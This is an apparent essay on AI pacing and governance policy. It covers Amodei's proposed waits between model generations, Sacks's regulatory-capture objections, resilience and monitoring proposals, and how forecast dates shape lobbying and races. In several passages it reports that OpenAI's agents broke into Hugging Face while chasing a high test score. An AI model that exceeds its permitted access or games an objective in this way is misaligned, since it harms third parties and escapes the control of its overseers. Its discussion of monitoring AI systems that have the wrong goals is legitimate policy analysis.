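4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator can extend the wait.
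5. Models that reach a given level of ability have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or release.

The fourth principle targets the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If a company needs *d* days to build a better model once it can use the previous one, and has to wait *w* days before using it, it can produce at most 365 ÷ (*d* + *w*) generations a year:

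| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would cut a company's pace by less than half if it needs four months per model, but by more than 90% if it needs a week. Amodei's rule would therefore do little harm if the intelligence explosion never came and would slow it greatly if it did. However, the rule would not limit how much each model could improve on the last, and researchers could keep using the older model while they waited. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Amodei calls a first step. On its own, that version would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

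Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. The AI Futures Project, however, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In November, when the group moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on course to give such an AI the goals they intended, and that using one with the wrong goals to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also thought China could probably steal the recipe for training such an AI.

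An early date does not settle the choice between these proposals. In March 2025 Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, about as early as any date the AI Futures Project has given. Amodei and the group differ mainly on whether companies can make such AI safe in time and whether governments could enforce a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wanted Amodei to say specifically whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Zvi also doubted that mandatory risk reports would do much to restrain a company determined to game them.

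### Sacks's objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, answered Amodei's September essay with "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI together set the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He thought they had commercial reasons to do so anyway, since they face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and customers want predictable models. He wrote that demanding particular regulations as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

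After the November essay he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that dominant companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb and startups cannot. He also argued that the rules would not suit the many small custom models businesses now use.

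Fixed compliance costs do favour large companies. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20% for a startup with $100 million. But Amodei's principles cover only companies whose models are at or near the frontier, so they would exempt a business that adapts a small model for its own use. Sacks's objection therefore applies to startups trying to reach the frontier, which already need enormous sums for chips.

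His earlier point, that companies can slow down by themselves, is better. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that when Amodei published his September essay, none of the companies backing it had named a model that it would delay. Anthropic has since postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027 to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused training in July after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

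But a company that slows down alone can delay the arrival of a dangerous model only by as long as its nearest rival is behind. Suppose the company waits six months and its rival is two months behind. The rival then builds such a model two months later than the first company would have, and the other four months of waiting only lose the first company its lead. If the two agree to wait and the next competitor is eight months behind, they can delay the model by up to eight months. Sacks told companies to make this kind of agreement, and dismissed the idea that the government would have to suspend antitrust law first. A longer delay would require the next competitor to join too, and Amodei says only a law can bind everyone.

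Sacks does not think a law could bind China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he told CBS News, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Amodei shares part of this fear, but he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter chip export controls to preserve that lead.

### Institutions and resilience

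Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced that they were starting a non-profit research organisation called STABL. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, including to people who want to misuse them. If so, training models to behave well is only a partial defence, because a person who can download a model can often undo that training.

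They therefore want three further kinds of protection. Developers should be able to monitor and control an AI even if it has the wrong goals. Likely targets, such as power grids and hospitals, need better defences against attack. Society should be able to limit the damage when those defences fail, which they call resilience and consider the most neglected of the three. They also want to both preserve and reform institutions, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed.

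*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) also favours resilience, but its reason is that leading experts disagree so much about how fast AI will progress. Its contributors argue that governments should therefore prepare to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. They reject waiting to see what happens, which they think served society badly with social media.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, a rule that concentrates AI in a few closely watched companies might make a runaway AI less likely, but it would give those companies more power over everyone else.

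Even so, both sides want to secure AI systems, monitor what agents do, and use independent tests to measure how much AI research AI can automate. STABL plans to repeat its tests of open-ended research as models improve, and Anthropic has let METR's evaluators inside the company. Kapoor and his co-authors accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they don't accept that it should be the main way to keep society safe.

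They agree on measures that impose little burden because those are worth taking even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Suppose an uncontrolled explosion would do 50 units of harm. A monitoring system that imposes a burden of 1 unit and prevents the harm is worth building if the chance of an explosion is above 2%. A long pause that imposes a burden of 20 units and prevents the same harm is worth it only if the chance is above 40%. Erdil puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, so he should want the monitoring but not the pause. Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, so he should prefer either measure to doing nothing.

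In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, apply similar reasoning to the employees' statement. They find three claims in it: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and being able to slow down would be a good response. They think all this is very uncertain, but they recommend "low-regret" steps, which have little downside if the danger proves overblown.

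### Watching nanotechnology

People have also made drastic proposals about molecular manufacturing. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that people should give up developing technologies such as self-replicating nanomachines. Since then, the organisations that have studied the subject most carefully have recommended much less drastic measures.

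Open Philanthropy's experts did not expect a breakthrough to surprise close observers, so watching the field is a good substitute for a large programme. Funders will probably still have time to respond if early machines appear. 80,000 Hours noted that few people were trying to guide the technology, which is usually a reason to join them. But it also noted that little money was going into developing the technology, which made guiding it less urgent.

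Snodin thought that two or three people should be studying how to prepare for advanced nanotechnology, but worried that too much attention could cause harm by speeding up its development. A programme to build molecular machines to learn how to control them would have this problem in an extreme form, because it would bring forward the danger it was meant to prevent.

This plan still looks right after the Ottawa company's results. A few specialists can follow the handful of teams that do mechanosynthesis, and a donor who waits for reloadable tools or moving parts loses little. The plan's weakness is that most of the chance of an early arrival depends on AI, which could shorten the warning, so the people watching the chemistry also need to watch how well AI designs and tests molecular devices.

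### Dates in charities, companies and lobbying

The clearest documented changes are in organisations that give advice or money. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose views can influence what many people do, announced that it would focus its new work on helping people prepare for AGI. One reason it gave was that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. MIRI, which had spent two decades on technical research, made policy and public communication its priorities in 2024 because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time. Coefficient Giving has also quickly increased its spending on AI.

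At Anthropic, dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run models, moved to safety and related work in the months before December 2026. Mynavi News reported that more than 100 others were in the process of moving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September, warning that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade.

Companies have also used dates in lobbying. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* covers the responses to a government consultation in March 2025. Anthropic told the government to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked officials to develop the ability to test such systems quickly, and recommended stronger controls on chip exports. Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to the risks, and asked for federal law to override state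 laws on frontier AI.

Three months later the date was central to a dispute in Congress, where Republicans wanted a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei replied that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", as Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported. The length of the ban mattered less to anyone who expected AI to change slowly. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but senators had many other reasons to oppose it, including states' rights and children's safety online.

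It is similarly hard to say how much a date contributed to the other decisions. 80,000 Hours already considered AI the most pressing problem before it changed its plans. Anthropic delayed its model after a summer of security incidents, which were a good reason to improve security whatever anyone thought about 2027. The September appeal, which all the leading companies backed, led to a voluntary accord at the White House but no new law within eleven weeks.

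### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Many critics think talk of superintelligence does harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing to people. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper criticised large language models, objected that the letter's signatories were worrying about an imaginary future. They said the real harms came from companies that exploit workers, take people's data and flood the world with synthetic text and images. In September 2026, TechRadar similarly complained that discussing hypothetical doom makes it easier to overlook less dramatic harms.

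Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose an analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers.

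In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large drop in concern about immediate harms would probably have shown up.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that people have a fixed supply of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about superintelligence without worrying less about automated welfare decisions, but a parliamentary committee cannot use the same afternoon for hearings on both. A few headlines in a survey also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Testing the institutional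 claim would require measuring hearings, grants and newspaper space before and after superintelligence became a popular subject.

The attempt to ban state laws shows that warnings about near-term AI can also help protect people from present harms. Amodei argued against the ban by pointing to the speed of AI and the dangers he expected within a few years, but the state laws he was defending include ones against present harms. His November proposals would also leave companies liable for damage they cause through carelessness. This is only one case, and a federal bill that dealt only with superintelligence and overrode state laws would be evidence for the critics' view instead.

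*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that it is a mistake to divide the two sets of problems, which have more in common than the people who work on them usually recognise. Work to make today's systems reliable and understandable can also help with more powerful ones, and the rules and institutions governments set up now will affect how they handle later AI.

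The Hugging Face break-in fits their argument well. It was a present harm, since OpenAI's agents damaged the security of a real company in 2026. The agents did it because they were pursuing a high test score, the kind of misplaced goal that people who fear superintelligence have long described. Better monitoring would help with both present harms and the risks from superintelligence. But a foundation with one grant left still has to choose between, say, an audit of hiring software and research on controlling superhuman AI, and it may find no project that serves both aims equally well.

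### Does an early date start a race?

If a country's leaders believe that superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 and that whoever builds it first will have a lasting advantage, each month matters far more to them than if they expected it in 2060. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that merely talking about AI as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and provoke a real race.

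At least one forecast with specific dates reached a senior politician. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. The scenario was meant to warn against racing, but when Douthat asked about a pause, Vance wondered what would happen if America stopped and China didn't.

The American and Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay both treated AI as a contest between countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's development and keep it out of the global governance of AI. Anthropic's 2025 submission gives that suspicion some support, since it combined an early date with a request for tighter export controls.

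None of this shows that early dates caused the race. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing for customers, and the United States had been restricting chip exports to China since 2022, before any of these warnings. The same fears have led to some cooperation. Amodei mentions an American agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the leading companies signed their September accord together. Nobody can know what the two governments would have done without the forecasts, so the effect of dates on the race remains a reasonable conjecture.

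### Dates and credibility

Researchers sometimes face pressure not to give a date. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, says reviewers have asked him to remove dates from his work. A reviewer may have a good reason, because a paper's arguments can be sound even if its forecast is only a guess, and a failed forecast could discredit them. But a paper without a date is harder to check or use. A reader who learns that AI might be dangerous "eventually" cannot tell whether to start a one-year project or a ten-year one.

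Nanotechnology is an older example of how dramatic forecasts can hurt the people who make them. Richard Smalley ended his 2003 exchange of letters with Drexler by accusing him and those around him of having "scared our children" with stories of self-replicating machines. Such stories probably made it easier for other scientists to distance themselves from Drexler, as McCray's history suggests. They also had technical objections, so it is hard to say how much the stories mattered.

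The AI Futures Project has changed its dates in public more often than most forecasters. In December 2025 it moved its central estimate three years later, and in January 2026 The Guardian reported the change under a headline about a leading AI expert who had delayed the possible destruction of humanity. The new estimate still left a substantial chance of the earlier date, but a reader could easily take the report as an admission that the danger had passed.

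When the group returned to 2027 in November 2026, Mother Jones covered the change as part of a wider alarm. The magazine called the original scenario "viral and doom-laden" and stressed that those raising the alarm belonged to a small circle, and that even most of them expected extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months. Its sharpest doubts were about METR's evidence and independence, not the group's changes of date. It also reported that some previously more sceptical observers had partly changed their minds.

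The revisions don't seem to have ended interest in early dates among people who follow AI closely. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October conference of AI researchers, executives and activists where the mood was close to panic. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the audience that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". But the attendees chose to go to an AI conference, so their reaction is a poor guide to the public's.

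Politicians have been more suspicious, but mainly of the companies' motives. Sacks called the fears a panic that people had an incentive to encourage before an election. Vance said it felt odd that AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse. A company that warns of superintelligence in 2027 while raising money to build it would face this suspicion even if all its past forecasts had been right.

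An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could measure how much a missed date reduces belief in later warnings. Researchers could give all participants the same warning, tell half of them that its source had revised an earlier forecast, and compare how much each group believed the warning. Press coverage alone cannot show this effect, because the revisions came at the same time as new evidence about AI.

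The revisions create a more practical problem for anyone who plans around a single year. A government that had based its policy on the AI Futures Project's central date would have relaxed in December 2025 and started to hurry eleven months later. The group's full probability distributions changed too, but they always included a serious chance of superhuman AI before 2030. A plan based on that chance would have needed much less rewriting.
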